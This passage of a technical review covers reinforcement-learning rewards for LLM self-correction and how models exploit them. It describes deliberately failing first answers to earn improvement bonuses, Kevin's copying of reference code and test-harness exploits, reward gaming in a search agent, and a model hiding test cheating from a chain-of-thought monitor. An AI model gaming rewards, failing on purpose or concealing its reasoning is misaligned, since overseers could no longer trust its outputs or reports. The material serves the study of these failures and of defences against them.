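Even with a discount factor of 0, the bonus could still favour worse first answers, though more weakly, through the choice of checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). For every reinforcement learning run, Kumar and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward, but they did not specify whether that reward included the bonus. If it did, then at α = 10 a checkpoint with accuracies of 60 per cent on the first attempt and 64 per cent on the second would score −9 × 0.60 + 11 × 0.64 = 1.64. One with 55 and 62 per cent would score 1.87, although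 it is worse on both attempts. Choosing by second-attempt accuracy on held-out problems would avoid this.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning, caused similar trouble long before language models. For example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to collect the reward repeatedly.

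*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures of this sort to extra rewards that do not come from a potential, which is a function that assigns a value to every state. When the extra reward does come from a potential, moving between two states earns the value of the new state minus the value of the old one, so an agent that goes round in a loop gains nothing extra. The paper shows that rewards of this form never change which behaviour is optimal. Any other change except rescaling the whole reward may alter the optimal behaviour, unless more is known about the task.

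SCoRe's bonus resembles a difference in potential, with a value of αr₁ before the revision and αr₂ after it. The missing piece is the move from the unanswered question, where the potential is 0, to the first answer. That move should earn αr₁. With this payment added, the total becomes

r₁ + αr₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = r₁ + (1 + α) × r₂

A right first answer now raises the total by 1, so failing first lowers the total unless it makes the revision more likely to be right. The table applies the three rewards to three invented models that each get 70 of 100 problems right on the second attempt. The bonus uses α = 2.

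| Model | First attempts right | No bonus | With bonus | With bonus and αr₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers well, then copies | 70 | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Corrects 10 mistakes | 60 | 130 | 150 | 270 |
| Always fails first | 0 | 70 | 210 | 210 |

With the extra reward, the model that always fails scores lowest, but the copying model again scores higher than the correcting one. The bonus now only gives the second answer more weight. Strictly, the theorem also requires the potential to return to 0 when the exchange ends. This removes αr₂ too, leaving the original r₁ + r₂ with the same optimum as before.

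Changing the reward values would not solve the problem. The copying and correcting models differ on 10 problems, which the copying model gets right twice and the correcting model gets wrong and then right. To favor the correcting model, the total reward must be higher for wrong-then-right than for right-then-right. A model that fails first on all 70 problems it can solve then scores even higher. This holds for any total calculated only from the two verdicts, because the verifier gives an honest mistake and a deliberate one the same score.

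SCoRe avoids the dilemma because its bonus applies only after the model has given its first answer, so the bonus can encourage a correction without encouraging the mistake.

### A reported case

Self-Disagreement lacks this protection, because its reward for a correction also reaches the first answer. In an appendix, Abbasloo and Cheng write that the exploit of degrading the first answer "is real and has been observed in this codebase". They don't identify the model or the reward involved, or report how much the first answers worsened. This appears to be the only published report of a model degrading its first answers in this way. It shows that the exploit can occur, but lacks the details needed to judge how easily.

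In one situation, the published reward is the same whether the model's first answer was right or wrong. The model earns 2.4 for keeping a right first answer against a wrong challenge. It also earns 2.4 for finding the right answer after both sides were wrong, because the doubled reward for the final answer exactly offsets the lost reward for the first.

But a model that fails first won't always face a wrong challenger. When the challenger is right, a correct verdict and a correct final answer earn only 1.4. Abbasloo and Cheng found that the challenger was right in 38 per cent of training exchanges that began with a wrong answer. At that rate, a model that always recovers earns an average of 0.62 × 2.4 + 0.38 × 1.4 = 2.02 by failing first, compared with 2.4 for giving a right answer and holding it. The multiplier for the final answer would have to rise from 2 to about 2.6 for failing first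 to earn more on average.

One test version gave a higher reward for failing first. It halved the reward for a right first answer to 0.5 and added 0.3 for a correction the model made itself. Keeping a right answer against a wrong challenge earned 0.5 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.9, while correcting a wrong answer when the challenger was also wrong earned 2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.7. Even without the 0.3 whenever the challenger was right, a model that always recovered would average about 2.2 by failing first.

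Nevertheless, first answers were not noticeably less accurate. After 150 training steps, this version got 70.6 per cent of 327 first answers right, against 71.0 per cent for the published reward, a difference of one question. Each version had only one training run, so the comparison could miss small effects. But the result shows that an incentive that exists in theory doesn't always change behaviour, at least over a short run.

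The likely reason is that training rarely sampled the rewarded sequence, a wrong answer followed by a right one. In tests with 17 challengers, the untrained Qwen model and its challenger were both wrong in 15.4 per cent of exchanges, and the model then found the right answer in 3.5 per cent of those, or about one exchange in 190 overall. Policy-gradient training can only reinforce what the model already sometimes does. A model that recovers more often would earn the reward more often, so the risk of learning to fail first may grow as correction improves.

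Leaving easy questions out of the training set may also have helped, because a model can most safely give a wrong first answer on those.

### The checks for it

Abbasloo and Cheng ran three checks on their trained models. The first compared first-answer accuracy at the same training step and found no fall in the versions trained on disagreement. They call this a control rather than a result because accuracy rose in every version, including one that rewarded only the first answer. A rise above the untrained model is weak evidence by itself, since training could improve first answers by five points while the incentive to fail first lowered them by three. Comparison with single-attempt training is more informative. On average across nine benchmarks, Self-Disagreement's first answers were 1.5 points more accurate than those of single-attempt training for Qwen and 0.1 points less accurate for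 Gemma. Neither figure suggests a large loss, though an average could hide losses on the easiest problems.

The second check measured how often the final answer repeated the challenger's. The rate was 69.3 per cent when training rewarded only the first answer, 70.5 per cent when the verdict was removed, and between 39.3 and 41.9 per cent in the versions that rewarded the verdict. The lower rates are evidence against one form of the exploit, in which the model fails first and then takes a right answer from the challenger, but not against the form in which it fails first and then gives an answer it knew from the start.

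The third check was for unreadable answers, which would be an easy way to fail. They made up less than 2 per cent of first and final answers in every version except SCoRe on Gemma, where 4.8 to 5.4 per cent of first attempts were unreadable. In Self-Disagreement, a model can't gain by failing this way, because an unreadable answer makes the reward for the whole exchange negative.

Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge that a model that rejects every challenge, including those it should accept, would pass all of the checks. The reward therefore includes a penalty for stubbornness.

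### Ways to remove the incentive

**Rewarding the first answer in full** keeps the whole exchange in one trajectory and needs no extra training stage. This reward must be at least as large as the most the model can gain by deliberately answering wrong and then correcting itself, so the designer has to recalculate it whenever another reward changes. Self-Disagreement's published values only just meet this condition when the challenger is wrong. With SCoRe's total reward, the equivalent first-answer reward also removes the preference for improvement.

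**A KL penalty on the first attempt** penalises the model for moving away from the base model's answers. SCoRe uses a strong one in its first stage to prevent copying. A KL penalty may not prevent deliberate failure, because a model can spoil a good solution by changing one digit at the end. If the base model gives that wrong digit a probability of 0.001 and the trained model always writes it, the KL divergence rises by only about ln(1000), or 6.9. The resulting penalty is 0.07 at SCoRe's second-stage strength of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.1 and 1.7 at 0.25. If the revision is certain to be right, failing first raises the reward by 1 at α = 2 and by 9 at α = 10. Only the penalty of 1.7 would outweigh the gain of 1, and none would come close to the gain of 9. A strong penalty also prevents the first answer from improving.

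**A fixed first answer**, as in the first stage of *MM-ReCoder*, keeps the model from learning to fail first, because no reward reaches that answer's tokens. It also means that a SCoRe-style bonus has no effect under GRPO. Since the first answer's reward, r₁, is the same for the whole group, subtracting the average removes −αr₁, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + α. This stage does not train the first attempt, so *MM-ReCoder* follows it with joint training of both attempts. An improvement bonus credited to both attempts during joint training can bring back the incentive to fail first, unless the first attempt's own reward outweighs it.

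The most direct remedy is to stop the revision's reward from flowing back to the first answer, because this removes the incentive to fail first, however large the bonus. The closest documented case of what can happen otherwise is the model in *PAG* that learned to call every answer wrong. It made its verdict worse rather than its first answer, but in both cases a worse earlier step makes a further reward available.

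Training can also credit each attempt separately when both are in a single output. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model writes a solution, a reflection and a second solution in one response, and each attempt's block of text gets its own reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did better on its second attempt than its first on MATH500, whether the researchers scored few samples or many.

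When each attempt is credited separately, the model can't learn to use the first attempt to prepare for the second. This limitation matters little when the first answer should simply be right, but it matters more when an early failure provides information, as in Minesweeper. Training for Ver@K passes credit back to earlier attempts without rewarding failure. Neither the exact formula that Ildiz and colleagues derive nor their CAL weights ever give a wrong first answer more credit than a right one.

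### Weak first answers without an incentive to fail

A two-attempt model can also have weak first answers because they received less training. SCoRe's first attempts on MATH were 1.8 points less accurate than those of the model trained on single attempts. Because SCoRe's first training stage deliberately limited how much first attempts could change, limited training explains the shortfall better than the model failing on purpose.

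Gemma 2 2B gives a clearer example. Its first attempts hardly improved when training targeted the later ones, but gained 6.4 points when training rewarded all three attempts. Kevin also had weaker first attempts under the discounting rule that led to the most improvement later. That rule always adds a kernel's own score to its credit, so a worse first kernel earned no bonus.

The SCoRe replication on the larger Gemma-2 9B is harder to interpret. The model's first answers were about four points less accurate than after single-attempt training, and the time spent on Stage I may not fully explain the loss. Gemma's unreadable first attempts may account for some of it. Abbasloo and Cheng describe the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns", which most naturally means that each attempt received only its own reward. If the revision's reward also counted in full towards the first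 attempt, α = 10 would have created a strong incentive to fail at first. That reading is unlikely because the same recipe gave Qwen first answers that were 1.2 points better than after single-attempt training.

Final accuracy also helps separate the explanations. A model that holds back an answer it already knows will show more wrong-to-right changes, but its final accuracy won't exceed what it could have reached at once. On HumanEval, SCoRe's revisions solved 18 more problems than the base model's first attempts. Its slightly weaker first attempts and much higher wrong-to-right rate could look like staged failure, but holding back known answers can't explain the 18 extra problems unless training also made the model better at answering directly. Training the same model on single attempts with the same data would show how much direct answering improved, which the gap between a model's own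 two attempts can't show.

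## Other ways to earn the reward without better answers

A reward usually measures something that tends to go with a good answer, such as careful checking, a passed test or a judge's approval. Training can therefore raise the measure without improving the answers. Two examples, behaviour collapse and deliberate first failure, depend on comparing one attempt with another. The exploits in this section don't need that comparison, so they can also appear without a bonus for improvement.

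### Paying for careful behaviour

A designer could add a small reward for every response in which the model re-checks its answer, to make it check its work. The model could earn this reward through confirmatory reflection, a re-check that only repeats the answer. A run with a search agent shows how a similar reward can fail, although that one was for careful searching, not correction.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer's words match the reference. Verma added four terms for behaviour:

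reward = F1 + a × grounding − b × searches − c × repeated queries − d × malformed calls

Grounding measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages, and the weights a to d are fixed. Every term counted toward the reward whether or not the answer was right.

At step 500, the model answered about 26.8 per cent of held-out questions correctly. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when the responses grew too long, and again at step 1,416, after Verma had doubled the length limit. The book's text places the split between reward and accuracy at step 1,302, but its table shows it by step 1,000.

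The logged figures don't quite match Verma's explanation that the model learned to look busy by searching many times and giving answers that seemed well supported. At step 1,000, the model made only about one search per question, and its grounding score was about 88 per cent. One search keeps the penalties low, and an answer copied from the retrieved passage counts as grounded even when it is wrong. Some of the questions need two or three searches, so a model that searches only once gets fewer questions right.

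Verma's fix was to multiply the behaviour terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

gate = F1 × σ(F1)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The table applies both rewards to two invented strategies, counting each answer as fully right or fully wrong.

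| Strategy | Right answers | Behaviour terms | Reward without gate | Reward with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search thoroughly | 40% | +0.1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Search once | 30% | +0.3 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Without the gate, training favours the less accurate strategy. With it, the behaviour terms pay only on right answers, and the order reverses.

Unlike an on-off gate, a smooth gate gives partly right answers some credit for good behaviour. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this matters little in policy-gradient training, which needs only the reward's value. The gate also cancels the penalties on wrong answers along with the bonuses, so a model that makes twenty useless searches and then answers wrongly gets no penalty for the searches. And as Verma warns, if the model hardly ever answers correctly, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from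 the behaviour terms.

The evidence that the gate cured the problem is limited. When Verma removed the gate from the later version of the training method, the model did worse but training didn't collapse. Something else in that version must have helped keep training stable, possibly Clip-Cov, a technique that keeps the model's outputs from becoming too uniform. When Verma removed the behaviour terms altogether, leaving F1 as the only reward, the model made many needless searches and training collapsed. Verma stopped that run at about step 600.

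The size of the original fall, from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, is also uncertain. Two later evaluations of a single trained model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. That difference is larger than the original fall, and Verma does not resolve it.

In self-correction, giving the checking bonus only when the answer is correct would stop a model from sacrificing accuracy to look as if it is checking its work. The model could still earn the bonus by answering correctly and then adding an empty re-check.

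### Copying the reference in Kevin

A verifier that runs code can also reward programs that avoid the task. Under Kevin's scoring, a program that just calls PyTorch is correct and runs at the standard speed, so it earns 1.3, while a correct kernel that the model actually wrote earns only 0.8 if it runs at half that speed.

In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, smaller models often exploited the reward. Some of their programs copied the reference code. Others put a faulty kernel inside a "try" block that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed, or defined the new program as an unchanged copy of the reference class. One of these models, with 7 billion parameters, failed to learn the task.

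Baronio and colleagues attribute the spread of such exploits to the way GRPO normalizes rewards when honest attempts fail. Suppose the model writes 16 kernels for a task, of which 15 are honest but fail and one copies the reference. The rewards are fifteen 0s and one 1.3, with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The copy gets an advantage of (1.3 − 0.08) ÷ 0.31, or about +3.9, and each honest failure gets −0.26. If seven of the honest kernels had also earned 1.3, the copy's advantage would have been only +1.

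Lowering the score for a copy wouldn't help when every other attempt fails. A copy that earned 0.01 would still get an advantage of +3.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. Training reinforces the exploit most on tasks the model can't do, where honest examples are most needed.

Training on several attempts can increase the reward for copying. Under Kevin's discount rule, if a model copies PyTorch four times in a row, its first attempt gets a return of 1.3 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064), or 2.11, compared with 0.56 for the failed first kernel in the earlier example. These figures come from the formula, and Baronio and colleagues do not report whether copying spread faster with several attempts than with one.

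They switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, so that legitimate kernels would succeed more often, but the exploits became subtler. Some tasks combine a slow operation, such as a convolution, with fast ones, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The model wrote its own code for the fast operations and left the convolution in PyTorch. The result was correct, but the model had not tried to speed up the operation worth speeding up.

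The researchers then gave a score of 0 to any program that used PyTorch's neural-network functions or contained the words "try", "except" or "pass" (a Python command that does nothing, which appeared in the copied classes). The test program had also run the reference just before the model's kernel, so the kernel could receive a block of memory that still held the right answers. A kernel that computed only part of the output could therefore pass the test. The researchers fixed this by running the model's kernel first.

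These checks are crude, since a legitimate program can contain "pass", and they block only the exploits that someone has noticed. They are still necessary after training, because on 39 of the 82 test tasks that Kevin solved, its best kernel was slower than PyTorch, so copying the reference would have earned a higher reward.

Models can also exploit partial credit. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels for compiling or running, the model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results, so they dropped that reward.

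### When the writer is also the judge

When there is no verifier, the model can score its own answers. In a self-refinement loop, the model rewrites an answer until it passes the model's own evaluation. This can raise the scores far more than the quality of the answers.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Gemma 3 4B judges solutions to Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the task is to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. The model approved 26 of 50 correct solutions and 21 of 50 incorrect ones, so its approval was a weak sign of correctness.

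Suppose this model keeps writing new solutions until it approves one. It solves 62 per cent of puzzles with two or three people, and each new solution has the same chance of being right. It approves 48 per cent of first solutions, and within four tries it approves a solution to 93 per cent of puzzles. But the share of approved solutions that are right is

(0.62 × 0.52) ÷ (0.62 × 0.52 + 0.38 × 0.42) = 0.67

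The approval rate almost doubles, while accuracy among approved solutions is only 5 points higher than among first solutions.

The real result may be worse, because this calculation treats every try as independent. If the model misunderstands a rule, it can make the same mistake in each solution and approve it each time. Averaging several verdicts on the same solution reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Training on these verdicts makes the approved mistakes more likely.

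### Training on the most common answer

A vote can also substitute for a verifier. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers a problem many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the answers that match it.

Rewarding the most common answer can work even when that answer is wrong. Suppose 4 of 20 answers agree on a wrong result, one is right and the other 15 are scattered among different wrong results. The program wrongly rewards the 4 and denies a reward to the right answer, but it correctly gives nothing to the other 15, so 75 per cent of the rewards match what a true verifier would give.

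But the rewards also make the model's answers more alike. If 18 of the 20 answers later give the popular wrong result, one is right and one gives a different wrong result, only 5 per cent of the rewards are correct. Once all 20 agree, every advantage under GRPO is zero, so the model can no longer learn from these answers to correct the mistake.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95 to 80 per cent, while the share of problems whose most common answer was right stayed at around 70 per cent.

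CoVerRL trains a model to verify its own answers. The model writes 32 answers per problem and judges up to eight of those that match the most common answer. If it rejects half or more of the answers it judges, the training program drops the problem. Otherwise, the model also judges an answer from the least common group. It earns a reward for approving the most common answer and for rejecting the least common one. When it rejects an answer, it writes six revisions and earns a reward for each one that matches the most common answer.

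The verifier learns from the same vote that it is meant to correct. This can still help, because the vote is right on most problems. The verifier can learn from those problems what faulty reasoning looks like and recognise it on problems where the vote is wrong.

During training, the share of wrong popular answers that the verifier caught rose from about 22 to nearly 50 per cent, while it rejected about 5 per cent of right ones. If 70 per cent of popular answers were right before filtering, these rates would leave 74 per cent right after filtering at the start of training and 82 per cent at the end. Pan and colleagues report 75 and 88 per cent. Better filtering therefore seems to explain about half of the reported rise, and more accurate popular answers the rest. More than 90 per cent of the rewards were correct throughout training.

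The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on three mathematics tests and one science test. Each arrow points from the accuracy of the first answer to the accuracy after any revision.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 → 27.1 | 33.1 → 33.0 | 36.9 → 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 → 22.0 | 30.0 → 29.4 | 33.2 → 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 → 28.5 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 43.8 → 45.8 |

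CoVerRL's final answers were 4.7 to 5.9 points more accurate than TTRL's. More than half of that lead was present in the first answers, and revision added about 2 points. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because CoVerRL let a token's probability rise by 28 per cent before the training limit took effect, compared with 20 per cent for TTRL, and the looser limit itself helps to keep answers varied.

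The filter also contributed less than training the verifier. On MATH500, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 71.9 per cent with the full method, 70.3 without the filter, and 64.6 without training the verifier, which is about the same as with TTRL.

Verdict accuracy should also be compared with the score from giving every answer the same verdict. After training, Qwen2.5-7B judged its MATH500 answers correctly 86.5 per cent of the time, up from 54.0. About 77 per cent of those answers were right, so approving all of them would have scored about 77 per cent. On AIME 2024, a much harder test, verdict accuracy rose from 12.9 to 58.8 per cent. The model solved only 14.6 per cent of those problems, so rejecting every answer would have scored about 85 per cent.

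Training a verifier on votes can also fail completely. Pan and colleagues combined TTRL with the method from *PAG* on the Llama model, and the verifier came to reject almost every answer, right or wrong. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45 per cent to nearly zero, and the accuracy of first answers then collapsed too. They blame an imbalance in the training examples, because popular answers resembled one another while wrong ones varied widely. CoVerRL uses equal numbers of each, but it also replaces PPO with GRPO, so the comparison doesn't show which change prevented the failure.

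### How far a model's own labels can take it

Pan and colleagues didn't include a model trained on true answers in their main comparison, so it doesn't show how much accuracy CoVerRL loses by training without them. Qi and colleagues measured this loss for a simpler kind of training, on Knights and Knaves puzzles.

Gemma 3 4B wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. In the main setup, the researchers labelled a solution right if at least 60 per cent of the verdicts approved it and wrong if at least 60 per cent rejected it. They discarded the rest. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses fixed pairs and makes the solution labelled right more likely relative to the one labelled wrong. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with labels from the true answers. The table shows accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people.

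| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| Own labels, one round | 40.7 |
| Own labels, pairs made by revising after feedback | 42.2 |
| Own labels, three rounds | 44.1 |
| Own labels, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 44.8 |
| True labels, one round | 46.6 |
| True labels, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 53.3 |

Qi and colleagues put the remaining gap between training on the model's own labels and training on true ones at 8 to 13 points, but the upper figure comes from comparing one round on the model's own labels with two on true labels. With equal training, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two. One round on the model's own labels followed by one on true labels gave 53.2 per cent, as good as two rounds on true labels. The model's own labels may therefore be a reasonable way to begin training, even though they can't replace true ones.

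The gap also depended on how well the model could judge solutions. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma approved 16 of 50 right solutions and 15 of 50 wrong ones. Training on its own revisions left its accuracy at 7.8 per cent, while true labels raised it to 12.5 per cent. The 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8 per cent with its own revisions and 53.6 per cent with true labels. After one round of training, the 4-billion-parameter model judged better, approving 31 of the 50 right solutions and 9 of the 50 wrong ones.

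Even these gains came mostly from solutions the model could already find. Over three rounds, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on a single try rose from 31.0 to 44.1 per cent, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 tries hardly changed, going from 78.0 to 78.8 per cent. Gains were small when the training problems included proofs and other questions without a simple check. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 89 per cent.

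### Rewarding words of doubt

Rewarding a model for appearing to correct itself can make its chain of thought less informative, even if accuracy doesn't fall. Researchers read the chain of thought to find out how the model reached an answer and whether it cheated. Phrases such as "wait, that can't be right" help with this only if the model writes them more often when something has gone wrong.

Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers are wrong, and a phrase expressing doubt appears in 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. An answer with the phrase then has a 72 per cent chance of being wrong. If training rewards the phrase until it appears in 95 per cent of right and wrong answers alike, that chance drops to 30 per cent, the same as for any answer. The answers look more careful, but the phrase no longer helps a reader tell which ones are wrong.

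In Kevin, the opening words of the chain of thought remained a useful sign of instability because no reward depended on them. At first, QwQ-32B always began its chain of thought with "Okay,". After about 40 training steps, odd openings such as "Okay Amigos" appeared. They became more common from about step 48, and repetitive nonsense followed some 15 steps later, so Baronio and colleagues used the openings as an early warning. If training had rewarded the normal opening, the model could have kept it while becoming just as unstable.

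In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained an OpenAI reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat the tests. It often described the cheating in its chain of thought, where a second model could detect it. When the researchers penalized such thoughts, the model learned to keep cheating without revealing its intention. A bonus for words of doubt pushes the text in a different direction, but it also scores the chain of thought separately from the model's actions.

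OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it does not give its automated graders the chain of thought, so they can't reward a phrase of doubt or penalise an admission there. Training can still change the chain, because policy-gradient methods usually give its tokens the same credit as the final answer. When Pan and colleagues turned off Qwen3's extended reasoning, its written checks shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 steps, leaving little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". The reward depended on the verdict and the format, so leaving out the reasons did not lower it.

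Hiding the model's text from the grader is harder when the method rewards written critiques. For example, the grader must see the critique to apply Bao and colleagues' rules for detecting invented claims. A designer can limit reward gaming by applying such rules only to a separate critique written for the next attempt, and by hiding the private reasoning before it from the grader.

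## How to tell whether revision improves answers

A trained model's second answers can improve because training made it better at the task in general, because the extra tokens helped, or because it had another try. Four comparisons help separate these explanations from self-correction.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A model trained on single attempts with the same data | Training improved answering in general |
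| Independent answers that cost as many tokens | The extra computation did the work |
| A retry that can't see the first answer | The model solved the problem afresh |
| A count of right answers spoiled | The model changes many answers, for better and worse |

SCoRe comes closest to passing all of these tests. Its revised answers beat those of a model trained on single attempts by 2.6 points, and it changed few right answers to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with independent sampling, though they counted samples rather than tokens. Their main experiments do not include a retry with the first answer hidden from the model.

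That control is easy to run. In the intrinsic setting, the program keeps the revision message and the length limit but removes the first answer from the input. In verifier-guided retry, the program tells the model that an earlier attempt failed but doesn't show it that attempt. If the second answer is as accurate as it was when the model could see its first answer, the model wasn't using the first answer.

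### What a second try is worth

A model that ignores its first answer can still have a high Ver@2. The table shows three invented models that each solve 60 per cent of problems on the first try and then make a second attempt independent of the first.

| Chance of solving each problem | Ver@2 | Failures solved on the retry | Answers changed in each direction without a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every problem | 84% | 60% | 24% |
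| 90% on half, 30% on the other half | 75% | 37.5% | 15% |
| 100% on six in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, both tries fail with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which leaves 84 per cent solved. In the last row, another try changes nothing. For two independent tries in general,

Ver@2 = 1 − (1 − average chance)² − variance of the chance across problems

The variance is 0 in the first row, 0.09 in the second and 0.24 in the third. A real model with a first-attempt accuracy of 60 per cent and a Ver@2 of 75 per cent might therefore be correcting its mistakes, ignoring its first answers or repeating its failures too often. To find out which, a researcher has to sample many independent answers to each problem and estimate the model's chance of solving it.

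Without a verifier, a fresh try has no net effect on accuracy because as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The last column gives the share that changes in each direction. A positive net gain in the intrinsic setting, like SCoRe's 4.4 points, therefore can't come from drawing a second answer from the same distribution as the first. But the model could have learned to answer better in the second turn regardless of what the first turn contains, and only the control with the hidden answer rules that out.

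Telling a model that its answer is wrong also gives it information. On a four-option question, a blind guess has a one in four chance of being right. If it is wrong, a second guess among the remaining options has a one in three chance. At least one of the two guesses is therefore right half the time, compared with 44 per cent if the second guess is drawn from all four options again.

Elimination can also help on open questions when a model favours a few answers. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, the right answer 30 per cent and another wrong answer 20 per cent. With two independent tries, at least one is right 51 per cent of the time. If the model never repeats a failed answer but otherwise keeps its preferences, this rises to 67.5 per cent. The model doesn't need to know why its first answer was wrong. Some of the advantage that Chung and colleagues measured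 over their single-attempt control could have come from elimination.

A further control is to show the model only the failed final answer, without the reasoning that led to it. This tests how much the model improves just by ruling that answer out, which in the trap task, for example, would be enough for a perfect score. Any additional benefit from showing the full attempt must come from the reasoning.

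### Revision against independent samples

Without a verifier, sampling two independent answers gives the same expected accuracy as sampling one, because a vote can't choose between them when they disagree. SCoRe therefore keeps its lead over single-attempt training when both are allowed two answers. With more samples, the most common answer is often better than a single one, so revision has to beat a stronger baseline.

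Kumar and colleagues ran this test with 32 samples per problem. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 per cent. Using the 32 samples for 16 first answers and one revision of each raised it by 10.5 per cent. Revising the 16 answers therefore helped more than sampling 16 more independent ones, by about 3 points if both gains start from the same baseline.

This is some of the better evidence that SCoRe's revisions do more than add another try, but it has two weaknesses. The experiment used only samples from a model trained to revise. A model trained on single attempts gave slightly better first answers, so it might have done better in the vote. The comparison also matched the number of samples but not the compute, because the model has to process the first answer before it can revise it.

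*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five independent programs on HumanEval. Repair used 11 to 54 per cent fewer tokens across four models, and the three stronger models solved at least as many problems with it. The models saw error messages during repair, so the result applies to verifier-guided retry. Some of the saving may come from stopping repair at the first success, if the comparison always generated all five independent programs.

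A small token budget can make a correction method look less effective than it is. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested several methods with a fixed number of new tokens and then with twice as many. Reflexion, which starts each solution again, gained most from the larger budget because it had often run out of tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the increase brought it within a point of the paper's own method, which keeps part of the original reasoning and continues from there.

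### Re-checks after the first answer

Reasoning models often keep going after reaching an answer, with phrases such as "let me double-check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these re-checks. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight models (7 to 685 billion parameters) on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark every line that stated a possible final answer. Human readers accepted 94 per cent of the marks in a sample of 100 chains.

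The researchers called the text between one stated answer and the next a reflection. Over 90 per cent of reflections were confirmatory, meaning they repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually less than 2 per cent were corrective, meaning they replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of a model's tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models re-checked more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

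The 2 per cent figure understates how useful re-checking is, because most re-checks follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. If 80 of 100 chains start with a right answer and each chain contains five re-checks, a model that fixes half of the 20 wrong answers makes 10 corrections in 500 re-checks, or 2 per cent. That would raise accuracy by 10 points, but the measured gains were much smaller.

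In an early-stopping experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect stated answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as one appeared. The table's last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the share of errors at the stopping point that disappeared when the model continued.

| Test | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy when stopped | Tokens saved | Errors removed by continuing |
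|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% | 17% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% | 30% |
| MATH500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% | 54% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28.4% | 14% |
| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 29.9% | 20% |

Continuing past the first detected answer removed about a fifth of the errors on average, and more than half on MATH500. These figures probably overstate the value of re-checks, since the detector sometimes mistakes an intermediate result for an answer and stops too soon. The average loss of 3.8 points from stopping early is also slightly larger than the biggest gain from reflection that the researchers measured directly in any model. When a second small model predicted which problems needed more re-checking, the loss fell to 2.9 points and the saving fell to 24.5 per cent of tokens.

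Whether those tokens are worth using depends on what else they could be used for. At the lengths in this experiment, ten full chains use about as many tokens as fourteen that stop at the first answer. A fair comparison would set a vote among the ten against a vote among the fourteen, but the published trade-off covers only single chains.

### What training on re-checks improves

Kang and colleagues also tested whether training teaches a model to use re-checks. They took correct solutions from stronger models and cut each one off after its first, second or later stated answer, up to the sixth. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each, with different amounts of re-checking. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

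Models trained on chains with six stated answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on chains with one, even though they saw only half as many problems because both training sets had the same number of tokens. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and re-checks for 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of re-checking per problem. The researchers suggest that long chains show a model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it get new problems right the first time.

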